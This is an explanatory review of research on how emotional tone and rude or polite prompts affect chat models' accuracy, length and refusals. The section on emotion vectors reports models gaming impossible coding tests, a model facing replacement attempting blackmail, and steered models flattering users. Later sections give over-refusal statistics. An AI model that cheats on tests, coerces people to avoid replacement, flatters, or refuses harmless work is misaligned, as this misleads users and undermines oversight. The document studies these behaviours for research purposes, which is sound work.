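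### Emotion concepts inside Claude

The post on X about triggering Claude's anxiety makes a claim about what happens inside the model, which accuracy scores can't test. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, Claude's developer, looked for representations of emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write about 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt the emotion but the text never named it. They then ran the stories through the model and recorded the list of numbers that it computed at each layer. If m(e) is the average list for stories about emotion e, and m is the average over all the emotions, then

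v(e) = m(e) − m

is the vector for that emotion. The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main ways in which the numbers vary across emotionally neutral conversations, since those have nothing to do with emotion.

An emotion vector is active when the model's current list of numbers points in the vector's direction. Researchers can use the vector to steer the model, as the TalkTuner researchers did with their estimate of the user's education.

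The vectors respond to what a message means, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, than when it was 1,000, with the rest of the message unchanged. News of a death activated "sad", and a story about a colleague stealing credit activated "angry".

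None of this shows that Claude feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns that influence the model's behavior much as an emotion influences a person's. The term refers only to what these patterns do, so a model could have functional emotions without experiencing anything. The same vectors also become active for the emotions of users and fictional characters, so an active "afraid" vector may only reflect the fear of a user or character.

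The researchers also did not find a lasting mood, though they caution that their methods could have missed a more persistent state. The vectors mostly track the emotion that matters for the next few words, although the model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation.

### What an insult activates

The researchers also sent the model antagonistic messages, such as "You're completely useless" and "Stop correcting me. I don't care if I'm wrong". The model usually replied calmly, and its "angry" vector stayed inactive. The researchers had built another vector from dialogues in which a character hides anger, and that one became active.

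Other tests led the researchers to think that the vector represents the act of deflecting an emotion that the situation suggests, rather than secret anger in Claude. The vector also activates when people say "I am not angry" despite having reason to be. Steering toward it made characters in a dialogue deny or play down their anger, and it had little effect on how often the model attempted blackmail in a separate test.

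They also built vectors for the emotions of the other person in a conversation. The vector for an angry person was most similar to those for a speaker who is "sorry", "guilty" or "docile". When the researchers steered the model toward it during a reply to "Hi, Claude", the model apologised for an inconvenience that nobody had mentioned.

This may help explain why Alnasser and colleagues found that harsher criticism brought more apologies. But most of the apologetic replies in their tests kept the original claim, so an apologetic state doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer. The antagonistic messages to Claude didn't test whether such a state makes answers less accurate, because they contained no factual question.

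### Desperation, cheating and agreement

Steering can make Claude's work worse. In one test, the model had to write code that summed lists of numbers within a time limit that ordinary code couldn't meet. The honest response was to say that the limit was unrealistic. But the numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so the model could pass by checking a few of them and applying a shortcut formula, which would give wrong totals for many other lists.

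In another test, an early version of the model played a company's AI assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. The table shows how often the model cheated on the first task and attempted blackmail in the second. The steering strength was 0.05, or 5% of the typical size of the model's internal numbers.

| Steering | Cheated on the code | Attempted blackmail |
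|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 100% | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 100% | 66% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly toward it. A model steered toward "desperate" could cheat without sounding desperate, so a user might not notice from its tone.

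Of these results, this one comes closest to linking a hostile user to worse answers, but it doesn't show that the hostility itself makes them worse. The "desperate" vector also became more active without steering, when the code kept failing its tests or the model detected how much of its text allowance it had used. A user who angrily reports the same bug ten times might have a similar effect. But the repeated failures alone might be enough, in which case a polite user with the same bug would get the same bad code. Researchers could test this by keeping the task and the failures the same, varying only the user's tone, and counting how often the model cheats.

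Steering the model toward the emotion vectors for "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made it more sycophantic, and steering it away from them made it harsher. One user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model politely put this down to coincidence and selective memory. When steered toward "loving", it told the user that their art was "a profound gift". In the Oxford experiment, warmth also increased agreement with false beliefs.

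The result for "calm" partly supports Plausibly Wrong's theory that models trained to stay calm become too quick to agree. But steering toward "calm" also made the model cheat less, so a calmer model might flatter its users more and still write better code. Just before the finished Sonnet 4.5 replied, its vectors for "exuberant" and "spiteful" were less active than in the base model, and those for "gloomy" and "reflective" were more active, so Anthropic's training did not simply make Claude calmer.

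## The 2024 Waseda study of politeness in three languages

The claim that rudeness makes chat models less accurate comes largely from an experiment at Waseda University in Japan. In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave several models the same tasks in English, Chinese and Japanese, worded from courteous to abusive. They expected rude prompts to lead to more mistakes, stronger biases and missing information, reasoning that people are less willing to help someone who insults them and that models mirror how people communicate. This is a version of the imitation explanation, and it doesn't depend on sycophancy.

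### Eight levels of politeness

Two of the researchers wrote four versions of each prompt, and native speakers helped add intermediate ones to make eight. Level 8 is the most polite and level 1 the rudest. Each version states the task, says what form the answer should take and rules something out. Three of the English versions for exam questions are:

- **Level 8** asks "Could you please answer the question below?", invites the model to "feel free to provide the number of the answer" and adds that "you don't need to provide any reasons".
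- **Level 4** says "Answer the question down below. Giving the number of the answer only", followed by "Do not give reasons".
- **Level 1** begins "Answer these question you scum bag!" It goes on to demand that the model reply only "by saying the number of the answer", and ends with a threat: "you know what will happen if I see any reasons".

Levels 3 and 2 are stiff or curt commands, such as "You are required to answer the question". Only level 1 contains an insult or a threat. The rudest Japanese prompt calls the model a bastard and hints at consequences, and the rudest Chinese one threatens it with death if it gives reasons.

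The researchers asked native speakers to rank the eight versions, with 8 points for the politest and 1 for the rudest. The average scores followed the intended order in all three languages. Chinese speakers gave the rudest prompt an average of 1.07 and Japanese speakers 1.18, so nearly everyone put it last. English speakers gave theirs 2.00, possibly because they disagreed about it or because about one in seven ranked the list upside down. They barely distinguished levels 7, 6 and 5, which averaged between 5.46 and 5.97.

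Yin and colleagues tested five models, all now obsolete. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did the tasks in all three languages. Llama-2-70B chat did them in English, ChatGLM3 in Chinese and Swallow-70B in Japanese.

### Exam scores in English

The English exam consisted of 100 four-option questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is for the base model Meta used to make Llama-2-70B chat.

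| Level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B chat | Llama-2-70B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (politest) | 60.02 | 75.82 | 55.11 | 54.72 |
| 7 | 58.32 | 78.74 | 55.26 | 54.84 |
| 6 | 57.96 | 78.56 | 52.23 | 54.75 |
| 5 | 58.07 | 78.21 | 50.82 | 53.74 |
| 4 | 57.86 | 79.09 | 51.74 | 52.32 |
| 3 | 59.44 | 73.86 | 49.02 | 53.51 |
| 2 | 57.14 | 76.56 | 51.28 | 54.09 |
| 1 (rudest) | 51.93 | 76.47 | 28.44 | 51.19 |

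GPT-3.5 scored at least five points lower with the abusive prompt than with any other version. Llama-2-70B chat's score fell by more than 20 points, to near the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4's score showed no such drop. Yin and colleagues describe its level 1 score as significantly lower than its scores at more polite levels, but that can't be true of level 8, where it scored slightly lower than at level 1.

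Politeness doesn't explain much of the variation between levels 8 and 2. GPT-3.5 got its second-best score with the stiff level 3 prompt, but GPT-4 got its worst. GPT-4's scores at levels 3 and 4 differ by more than five points, although neither prompt is abusive. Each level had only one wording for the exam, so a difference between levels could come from any quirk of the wording.

Later tests with other rude wordings gave different results. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that very rude prompts did only slightly worse on newer models, and *Mind Your Tone* (2025) found that rude prompts did better than polite ones.

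### Exam scores in Chinese and Japanese

For Chinese, the researchers used C-Eval, a set of exam questions. Its scoring tool marked only part of their sample, so a perfect score is below 100. No comparable Japanese exam existed, so they had translators adapt MMLU and added questions on subjects such as Japanese history. The table shows four of the eight politeness levels.

| Level | GPT-3.5, Chinese | GPT-4, Chinese | ChatGLM3, Chinese | GPT-3.5, Japanese | GPT-4, Japanese | Swallow-70B, Japanese |
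|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20.85 | 29.73 | 20.58 | 49.96 | 71.98 | 38.23 |
| 4 | 23.32 | 30.60 | 20.28 | 50.52 | 73.63 | 37.40 |
| 2 | 22.52 | 30.27 | 19.35 | 51.98 | 73.13 | 38.62 |
| 1 | 19.57 | 29.90 | 20.67 | 44.80 | 71.23 | 33.30 |

In Chinese, ChatGLM3 did slightly better on prompts that threatened it with death than on the most polite prompts, while GPT-3.5 did badly at both extremes. Yin and colleagues suggest that very polite wording is rare in Chinese exams, so the models had less training on it. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 scored highest with the blunt command at level 2 and seven points lower at level 1.

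Across the three languages, level 1 produced the lowest score in six of nine cases. The study therefore supports only the claim that several models did worse when a prompt combined abuse with a threat, but bluntness alone had no consistent effect.

### Shorter summaries

Users who say rude prompts get worse answers often mean shorter answers. The researchers asked each model to summarise 500 news articles per language in two or three sentences. From level 8 to level 1, the average length of GPT-4's summaries fell from 68 words to 61 in English and from 133 characters to 96 in Chinese. But GPT-3.5's Japanese summaries grew from 131 characters to 188.

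The prompts' length instructions may have caused some of the shortening. The level 8 prompt tells the model it doesn't "need to" write more than three sentences, while the level 1 prompt threatens an unspecified punishment if it does. A model that follows instructions should write less at level 1 even if the insult has no effect.

Ruder prompts didn't make the English summaries worse by the study's measures, which compare a summary with a reference version. GPT-4's score for overlapping word sequences rose from 20.42 at level 8 to 21.77 at level 1, where the prompt calls the model a scum bag. Llama-2-70B chat's score barely changed, from 20.02 to 20.09, although its exam score had fallen sharply.

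### More erratic judgments

The third task tested for stereotypes. The models labelled sentences as positive, neutral or negative. The sentences came in pairs that differed only in a word such as "old" or "young", and the bias index is

bias index = 100 × (pairs with two different labels) / (all pairs)

At level 1, GPT-3.5's index for age in Chinese was 57, compared with 26 to 33 at the other levels. ChatGLM3's was 50, compared with 7 to 13. Yin and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 rarely refused to answer in Chinese. These results are their best evidence that abuse can change what a model answers as well as whether it answers.

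The models may not have become more prejudiced, however, because erratic answers also raise the index. A model that picked one of the three labels at random would give different labels to about 67% of pairs. The Llama base model scored between 52 and 76 at every level of politeness. The researchers take the chat model's much lower scores as proof that fine-tuning reduces bias, but the base model's inability to do the task consistently may explain part of the difference.

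In English, refusals distort the bias index in both directions. When the prompt was very rude, GPT-3.5 often refused to label either sentence in a pair, which made it look unbiased. Llama-2-70B chat tended to refuse one sentence and label the other, which counted as bias. Its index for social class was 33 at level 1 and between 12 and 15 at the other levels.

### The chat model and its base model

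The comparison between Llama-2-70B chat and its base model comes closest to directly testing whether preference training makes a model sensitive to rudeness. From politeness level 8 to level 1, the chat model's score on the English exam fell by 26.7 points and the base model's by 3.5. Yin and colleagues infer that sensitivity to politeness comes mainly from fine-tuning, meaning training on example dialogues combined with RLHF.

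Most of that difference comes from a single prompt. From level 8 to level 2, the chat model lost 3.8 points and the base model lost 0.6. A straight line fitted to these seven levels falls by 0.87 points per level for the chat model and 0.25 for the base model. The chat model therefore seems somewhat more sensitive to ordinary courtesy, but the effect is small. With 5,700 questions, chance could produce a gap of nearly two points between two scores.

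The researchers also reworded the prompts for the base model, trying to preserve their meaning, so the two models did not get the same prompts. A later result on a different kind of prompt suggests that this matters. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports a test in which the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B were given a wrong answer in the same words. The ten components that did most to carry that wrong answer toward the model's own answer had almost identical effects in the two versions, 0.118 and 0.117, without the doubling reported for the same pair of models.

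Even a perfectly matched comparison would not isolate the effect of preference training, because Llama-2-70B chat had also learned from example dialogues. The Japanese model, Swallow-70B, helps here because it had no RLHF, as Yin and colleagues confirm. TokyoTech-LLM's *Swallow* (2023), the developers' description of the model family, says that the tuned versions used supervised fine-tuning, which means training on examples, and had not been tuned for human intent or safety.

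Swallow-70B's score still fell from 38.62 at level 2 to 33.30 at level 1. The score of GPT-3.5, which did have preference training, fell from 51.98 to 44.80 on the same Japanese questions. Both scores fell by about 14%, so a drop of this size can occur without preference training. Preference training could still explain why Llama-2-70B chat's score fell so much more, but so could other parts of its training.

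### Refusals that count as errors

Developers also train chat models to decline abusive or dangerous requests, and a refusal earned no marks on this exam. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the number of the right option appeared anywhere in the reply. If a model declines a share f of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, then

score = (1 − f) × a

If Llama-2-70B chat kept its level 2 accuracy of 51.28% on the questions it answered, it would score 28.44% by refusing about 45% of them all. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 in English gives a refusal rate of about 9%. But a model that answered every question and got 28.44% right would earn the same score, so we can't tell refusals from wrong answers using the scores alone.

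The paper's appendix quotes refusals to answer MMLU questions but gives no counts. Llama-2-70B chat declined to answer "questions that contain threatening language or use derogatory terms" and asked the user to rephrase. GPT-3.5 replied only that it couldn't answer in the requested format.

Refusal is the more likely explanation for most of Llama's fall, because this model refused unusually often. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave it 250 harmless questions that sound harmful, such as where to buy a can of coke. It fully refused 38% of them with its original system prompt and 14% without one. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about fictional characters' private details. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to oversensitivity to particular words, and the level 1 prompt contains several words that might trigger a refusal in such a model.

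On the summarization task, however, Llama-2-70B chat's overlap score didn't drop sharply at level 1, as it should have if the model had refused 45% of the articles. Perhaps the insult mattered less when a long article followed it. The normal summaries are evidence that the abuse didn't damage the model's general ability to understand text.

Some of the non-answers in the appendix look more like imitation. One Japanese reply from GPT-3.5 used the same rough word for "you" as the abusive prompt, told the user to supply the option number and argued that giving reasons was important. In the bias test, Swallow-70B called the user a bastard in return, then agreed with a stereotype about men. These are single examples, but a model that copies a prompt's rudeness can lose marks without sycophancy or a principled refusal.

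The scoring rule could also raise scores, because a model that explained its choice or listed several options might mention the right number by accident. Stricter rules, though, can make accuracy vary more between prompts. In one comparison reported in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), a model's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts when a program extracted answers by rigid rules, but varied by only 17 points when an AI judge graded them. The Waseda rule is less rigid, but it doesn't separate missing answers from wrong ones. Ibrahim and colleagues later made that distinction on most of their tests by searching replies for phrases such as "i cannot" and "as an ai".

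Newer models can still withhold answers because of a message's tone. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a statement of distress before otherwise unchanged requests from safety tests. The share of harmless requests that got no real answer rose from 5.7% to 22.9% for Qwen3-8B, and from 18.2% to 21.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some replies offered comfort and ignored the question. The messages were distressed rather than insulting, but an accuracy test would still count the missing answers as wrong.

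### Separating the insult from the threat

The level 1 prompt combines an insult, a threat and clumsy English, so a low score can't show which of them caused it. The threat may matter most, since it can trigger an objection from a safety-trained model even when name-calling doesn't. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), a larger follow-up to the 2025 paper of the same name, tested insults and threats separately. Threats scored lower than insults in three of four models. But in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), the same researchers used prefixes of similar length and asked for step-by-step answers, and threats scored within 1.6 points of the neutral prompt in all four.

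Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi (2026), in *DoubtBench*, developed a design that could settle the matter. They studied prompts that tell a model to doubt itself and check its work. To separate the two instructions, they tested each alone, both together and neither. Applied to the Waseda prompt, the same method would give

effect of the insult = accuracy with insult and threat − accuracy with threat alone

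Adding bad grammar as another factor would require eight prompts instead of four.

Ahuja and colleagues also tested two versions of Tülu 3 8B, one trained only on examples and one that then received preference training as well. With the combined doubt-and-check prompt and no request for visible reasoning, the first version ran out of space before its final answer in 7.8% of replies, compared with 0.8% for the second. They counted unfinished replies as wrong but published the rates separately. Without those rates, a reader might have mistaken the missing answers for worse reasoning and concluded that preference training improved it.

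### Later comparisons of base and chat models

It seems unlikely that the base Llama model's loss was small because it failed to detect the hostility. Later comparisons of base and chat models have looked at emotion rather than accuracy after an insult. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used probes on a smaller Llama model to detect emotion in clinical descriptions without emotion words. The probes scored 0.988 on the base version and 0.981 on the chat version, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A base model may therefore detect an angry tone about as well as a chat model, and differ mainly in how it responds.

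Training changes that response differently depending on the developer. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) had base and chat versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue the same partly written replies, then scored the continuations for expressions of frustration and despair. On number puzzles, the three base models behaved similarly, but further training made Gemma express more distress and the other two less. From a neutral opening, the Gemma chat model wrote highly frustrated text 6% of the time. Its base model did so 2% of the time, and the Qwen and OLMo chat models never did.

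The result concerns distress, not accuracy, but it is still a reason not to generalise from one pair of models. The 26.7-point fall may reflect how Meta trained Llama 2 to handle abuse more than any general effect of preference training.

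## The 2025 Penn State study in which rude prompts did better, and its retests

In October 2025, two researchers at Pennsylvania State University reported that GPT-4o got more exam-style questions right when the prompt included a taunt, the opposite of the Waseda result. This is what we would expect if models try harder to satisfy an angry user, as Brin's remark about threats implies. Later tests, including the researchers' own, mostly failed to reproduce the result.

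### Fifty questions in five tones

Dobariya and Kumar had ChatGPT's Deep Research feature write 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history. In one of them, Jake gives half his money to his brother, spends $5 and has $10 left, and the model has to pick the amount he started with. Each question came in five versions that differed in the prefix:

- **Very polite:** "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?"
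- **Polite:** "Could you please solve this problem"
- **Neutral:** the question alone
- **Rude:** "If you're not completely clueless, answer this"
- **Very rude:** "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

These taunts are much milder than the rudest Waseda prompt, which combined abuse with a threat. Every prompt, even the very rude ones, also began with the same polite instruction, which used the word "please" and told GPT-4o to forget the session so far and reply with only the letter of the correct answer.

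The researchers ran the whole set ten times. GPT-4o's average score rose with each step toward rudeness, from 80.8% on the very polite prompts to 84.8% on the very rude ones. They compared the tones in pairs with a t-test, which checks whether an average difference is larger than chance would usually produce. Eight of the ten pairs differed significantly.

### Why ten runs are not ten tests

Those t-tests treated the ten runs as ten observations, but each run used the same 50 questions. Scores varied little between runs, from 80% to 82% for very polite prompts and from 82% to 86% for very rude ones. This is good evidence that GPT-4o scored higher on these questions with these rude prefixes, but no evidence about other questions. If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, all ten runs would be identical, and even a one-question difference between tones would appear certain.

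A test that generalises has to count questions. On a 50-question exam, four points is two questions. Take the simplest case, in which two questions changed from wrong to right and the other 48 stayed the same. If tone made no difference, each changed question would be as likely to get worse as to get better. The chance that both would change in the same direction is

p = 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5

which is no better than a coin toss. When n questions all change in the same direction, p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. Five questions give 0.063 and six give 0.031, so at least six would have to change together to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. That is 12 points on this exam. If questions changed in both directions, the evidence would be weaker still: five improvements and three losses also make a net gain of two questions, with a p of 0.73.

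This calculation, called a sign test, simplifies the data, because a question's average score over ten runs can change by a fraction. But repeating the runs can't make up for having so few questions.

Kumar's conclusion seems more modest than the headlines. In an email that Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted, Kumar said that conversational interfaces have drawbacks and that "there is some value in APIs that are structured", meaning interfaces that take input in a fixed form.

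### The same questions in February 2026

In February 2026, Dobariya and Kumar gave GPT-4o the 50 questions again and also tested three newer models on them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o in both tests and for the newer model whose scores varied most.

| Tone | GPT-4o, 2025 | GPT-4o, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8 | 82.2 | 90 |
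| Polite | 81.4 | 81.8 | 88 |
| Neutral | 82.2 | 80.4 | 84 |
| Rude | 82.8 | 80.6 | 90 |
| Very rude | 84.8 | 82.6 | 92 |

The gap between very rude and very polite prompts shrank from 4 points to 0.4, and scores no longer rose steadily with rudeness. GPT-4o's score on the neutral prompts, which had no prefix, fell by 1.8 points between the two tests. OpenAI may have changed the model in between, or some setting may have differed. Either way, scores can shift by about half the size of the original effect with no change of tone.

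Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did better with every prefix than without one, and best with the very rude ones. It gave the same answers on every run, so run-level statistics are useless. Its largest gap, between neutral and very rude prompts, is four questions. Even if those were the only four answers that changed, p would be 0.125.

The other two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-nano, got at least 97% right in every tone, so tone made little difference to their scores. These scores also resolve a concern about the original study's answer key. Deep Research had written both the questions and the key, so the key could have contained many errors, but the two newer models' answers matched nearly all of it.

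### A test with 1,446 questions

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* used a better design. Its researchers took one very polite and one very rude prefix from the Penn State study, kept the letter-only instruction, and applied them to 1,446 MMLU questions on anatomy, astronomy, biology, US history, philosophy and law. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They again did ten runs, but they averaged these for each question first and then compared each question with itself in another tone. The uncertainty in the average difference is then

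95% interval = average difference ± t × s / √N

where N is the number of questions, s is the standard deviation of the differences across questions, and t is about 2. If the interval excludes zero, the difference is statistically significant.

The intervals for GPT-4o mini imply that s, for neutral against very rude prompts, was between about 14 and 21 points depending on the subject. With the earlier study's 50 questions, an s of that size gives an interval of roughly ±4 to ±6 points. If GPT-4o's answers were about as variable, the choice of questions alone could have produced that study's four-point gap.

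Very rude prompts scored lower in 27 of 36 comparisons with neutral or very polite ones, higher in five, and the same in four. But that count uses each very rude score twice. Compared with neutral prompts alone, they scored lower in 12 of 18 comparisons, higher in two, and the same in four. When the results are weighted by the number of questions in each subject group, very rude prompts lowered Llama 4 Scout's score by about 1.6 points and GPT-4o mini's by about 1.2, and barely changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

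Only four of the 54 differences in single subjects were significant. Neutral prompts beat very rude ones on philosophy by 3.11 points for GPT-4o mini and 3.22 for Llama 4 Scout, and on law by 1.93 points for Llama 4 Scout. Neutral prompts also beat very polite ones on philosophy by 2.14 points for GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no significant differences. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, and about three would come out significant by chance even if tone had no effect.

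The paper also contains some slips. According to its abstract, significant effects appeared only in the humanities, but when the researchers pooled the science subjects, GPT-4o mini scored significantly higher with very polite prompts than with very rude ones, by 1.39 points. Some intervals also aren't centred on the reported difference, although the formula requires them to be. For Llama 4 Scout on anatomy, one difference is given as 1.73 points, but its interval runs from −3.25 to 3.75, which is centred on 0.25. The model's other two anatomy comparisons also imply 0.25, so 1.73 is probably a misprint. The intervals for the four significant results are centred correctly.

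Rudeness therefore seems more likely to make some models' answers slightly worse than to improve them. It is hard to predict which models will do worse, and Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) also found in *No Universal Courtesy* that the effect differs between models and languages.

### "Please" and "I order you"

A Wharton School test shows how a small set of questions can mislead. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 PhD-level science questions, with 100 attempts at each. Half of the prompts began "Please answer the following question" and half "I order you to answer the following question". The order is blunt but not insulting, so the comparison tests courtesy more than hostility.

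The wording could greatly change GPT-4o's success rate on a single question. On one question, the rate differed by 61 percentage points between the two openings, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. These are the most extreme of 198 questions, but with 100 attempts in each condition, luck is not a plausible explanation for such large gaps.

Over the whole set, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The researchers counted how many questions each model got right every time, at least 90% of the time, or more than half the time. For GPT-4o, "please" and "I order you" didn't differ significantly on any of these measures. GPT-4o mini did about six points better with "please" on the most lenient measure, but the researchers made many comparisons and didn't correct for that. Removing the instruction about answer format from the usual test prompt had a larger effect, cutting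 the share of questions the models got right every time by about 9 points for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4o mini.

This could explain the original Penn State result. Changing a few words can reliably help a model with one question and hurt it with another, for reasons nobody understands, and a set of 50 questions may happen to contain more that the rude wording helps. The t-tests would then be detecting a real effect of the wording on those questions that has nothing to do with rudeness in general.

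### Seven tones, with and without reasoning

The Penn State researchers, Dobariya and Kumar, later ran larger tests. In the paper with the 2026 rerun, they took ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 570 in all, and again asked for only the letter of the answer. They added prompts that flatter the model ("you are never wrong") and prompts that threaten it ("I will destroy you"). One of the threats also insults the model, calling it the worst of all scumbags.

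In July 2026, Kumar and Dobariya used the same 570 questions with new prefixes of similar length, and told the models to show their reasoning step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies. "Letter" is the letter-only test and "steps" is the test with reasoning.

| Tone | GPT-4o, letter | GPT-4o, steps | GPT-5-nano, letter | GPT-5-nano, steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash, letter | Gemini 2.5 Flash, steps | Flash Lite, letter | Flash Lite, steps |
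|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80.8 | 88.6 | 78.1 | 86.3 | 89.8 | 89.2 | 60.5 | 86.8 |
| Very polite | 81.0 | 88.5 | 80.3 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 88.5 | 72.6 | 86.5 |
| Polite | 81.0 | 88.7 | 81.1 | 86.2 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 87.7 |
| Neutral | 81.3 | 87.8 | 82.4 | 86.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 70.9 | 88.2 |
| Rude | 81.0 | 89.0 | 79.8 | 86.8 | 90.3 | 87.7 | 72.5 | 85.3 |
| Very rude | 81.2 | 88.2 | 78.0 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
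| Threatening | 79.3 | 88.7 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 90.7 | 88.6 | 64.2 | 87.0 |

GPT-4o, the model used in the 2025 study, did not consistently do better with rude prompts. In the letter-only test, it did best with neutral prompts. When it reasoned step by step, it did best with the rude prefix and worst with the neutral one, but its scores in all seven tones fell within 1.2 points, or about seven questions. Very polite prompts got 88.47% and very rude ones 88.16%, a difference of less than two questions out of 570. In the 2025 study, very rude prompts had led by four points.

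Two models were sensitive to tone when they had to answer with only a letter. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical answers on each run, so the researchers compared questions instead of runs. It scored 3.9 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, 6.7 lower with threats and 10.4 lower with flattery. All three drops remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-5-nano lost 11 points with threats.

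Most of this sensitivity disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning. The gap between GPT-5-nano's best and worst tones fell from 11 points to less than one, and Flash Lite's fell from over 12 to three. A likely reason is that a few odd words can change a close decision when a model must answer immediately with one letter, whereas a written solution gives the content of the question more influence. The prefixes also changed between the two studies, so the reasoning may not explain the whole drop. But most people let a chat model explain its answer, so the letter-only results probably exaggerate the effect of tone for them.

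Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone switches a model between modes of reasoning. They propose that threats make GPT-5-nano spend its effort on safety checks but make Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more deeply, and that flattery makes models favor agreement over facts. They call this explanation speculative. One later result fits it. When the researchers turned off Gemini 2.5 Flash's hidden reasoning in July, threatening prompts, which had been its best, scored 1.6 points below neutral ones. The idea about flattery is harder to accept, because a user who praises the model and then asks an exam question hasn't given an answer for it to agree with.

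### Rude prompts that also ask for short answers

Tone seemed to affect the length of replies more than their accuracy. Kumar and Dobariya counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each step-by-step reply, and the table gives the averages.

| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 291 | 1,373 | 928 | 1,943 |
| Very polite | 286 | 1,379 | 895 | 1,979 |
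| Polite | 277 | 1,366 | 939 | 2,195 |
| Neutral | 270 | 1,216 | 800 | 1,222 |
| Rude | 223 | 1,199 | 725 | 1,652 |
| Very rude | 261 | 1,278 | 798 | 1,822 |
| Threatening | 261 | 1,234 | 942 | 1,605 |

The researchers report that reply length varied by up to 44.3%, which is how much shorter Flash Lite's replies were to neutral prompts than to polite ones. Its replies to polite prompts were therefore 80% longer than its replies to neutral ones.

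The prefixes differ in what they request as well as in tone, so the instructions alone could explain the shorter replies, as with the Waseda summaries. The rude prefix includes "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", and the very rude one asks for an answer "without any useless commentary". The polite one asks the model to consider the question carefully. Even the neutral prefix asks for a single letter, which contradicts the instruction to show every step.

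*Does Being Rude to AI Work?* (Bennett, 2026), a blog post from Arize, which sells tools for testing AI applications, compared polite, neutral and hostile prompts on six models. Bennett reports that much of the apparent saving from rude prompts disappeared once tone was separated from instructions to be brief. A vendor's blog post is weak evidence, but the finding could be checked with the same four-prompt design that could separate the Waseda insult from its threat, since it would also separate rudeness from brevity.

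Shorter replies were not always less accurate. GPT-4o gave its shortest replies and scored highest with the rude prefix. Flash Lite's replies were 35% longer with the rude prefix than with the neutral one, but it scored three points lower.

Kumar and Dobariya looked into that last result and found 25 questions that Flash Lite got right with the neutral prefix and wrong with the rude one. The net difference was 17 questions, so it must have got eight right only with the rude prefix. A sign test on 25 against eight gives a p of about 0.005, so this is one of the better-supported harms from a rude prompt. However, the demand to hurry may have caused it, rather than the rudeness. In about 20 of the 25 cases, the model chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut.

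The paper includes three of these cases, and only one clearly supports its interpretation. In that one, the model was asked for the shape of the thionyl chloride molecule and at first overlooked a pair of electrons under both prefixes. It noticed and corrected the mistake with the neutral prefix, but stopped at the wrong answer with the rude one.

In the second case, the question consisted of the words "Cultural homogenization" and four sets of numbers. The list that the numbers referred to was missing. After the rude prefix, the model replied that nobody could determine the answer. After the neutral one, it guessed what the list might have contained and happened to be right. The guess earns credit on the exam, but many users would prefer to be told honestly that the answer can't be determined.

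The third case concerns a cannon on a truck that moves forward at 5 metres per second. The cannon fires at 50 metres per second, and the model has to choose the angle that sends the ball farthest. The answer key says 49°. After the neutral prefix, the model worked through more than 10,000 tokens and chose 49°. After the rude one, it ignored the truck and gave the textbook answer of 45°. But for a cannon at ground level, the range is

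range = (5 + 50 cos θ) × (100 sin θ) / g

where θ is the angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This gives about 291.2 metres at 45° and 291.1 metres at 49°. The best possible angle is close to 47°, and of the options on offer, 45° wins by about five centimetres. The reply to the rude prompt was therefore right for a bad reason, and the long reply reached 49° through an arithmetic slip. Correcting the key for this question makes the count 24 against nine and raises p to about 0.014.

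### Newer models and larger samples

In *Sticks and Stones*, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues tested five frontier models from 2026 with enough questions to detect small effects. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran 28,000 trials on four reasoning benchmarks, comparing neutral prompts with positive and negative emotional framings at three levels of intensity. They tested a sycophancy theory, under which praise should lower accuracy, against a stress theory, under which threats should lower it.

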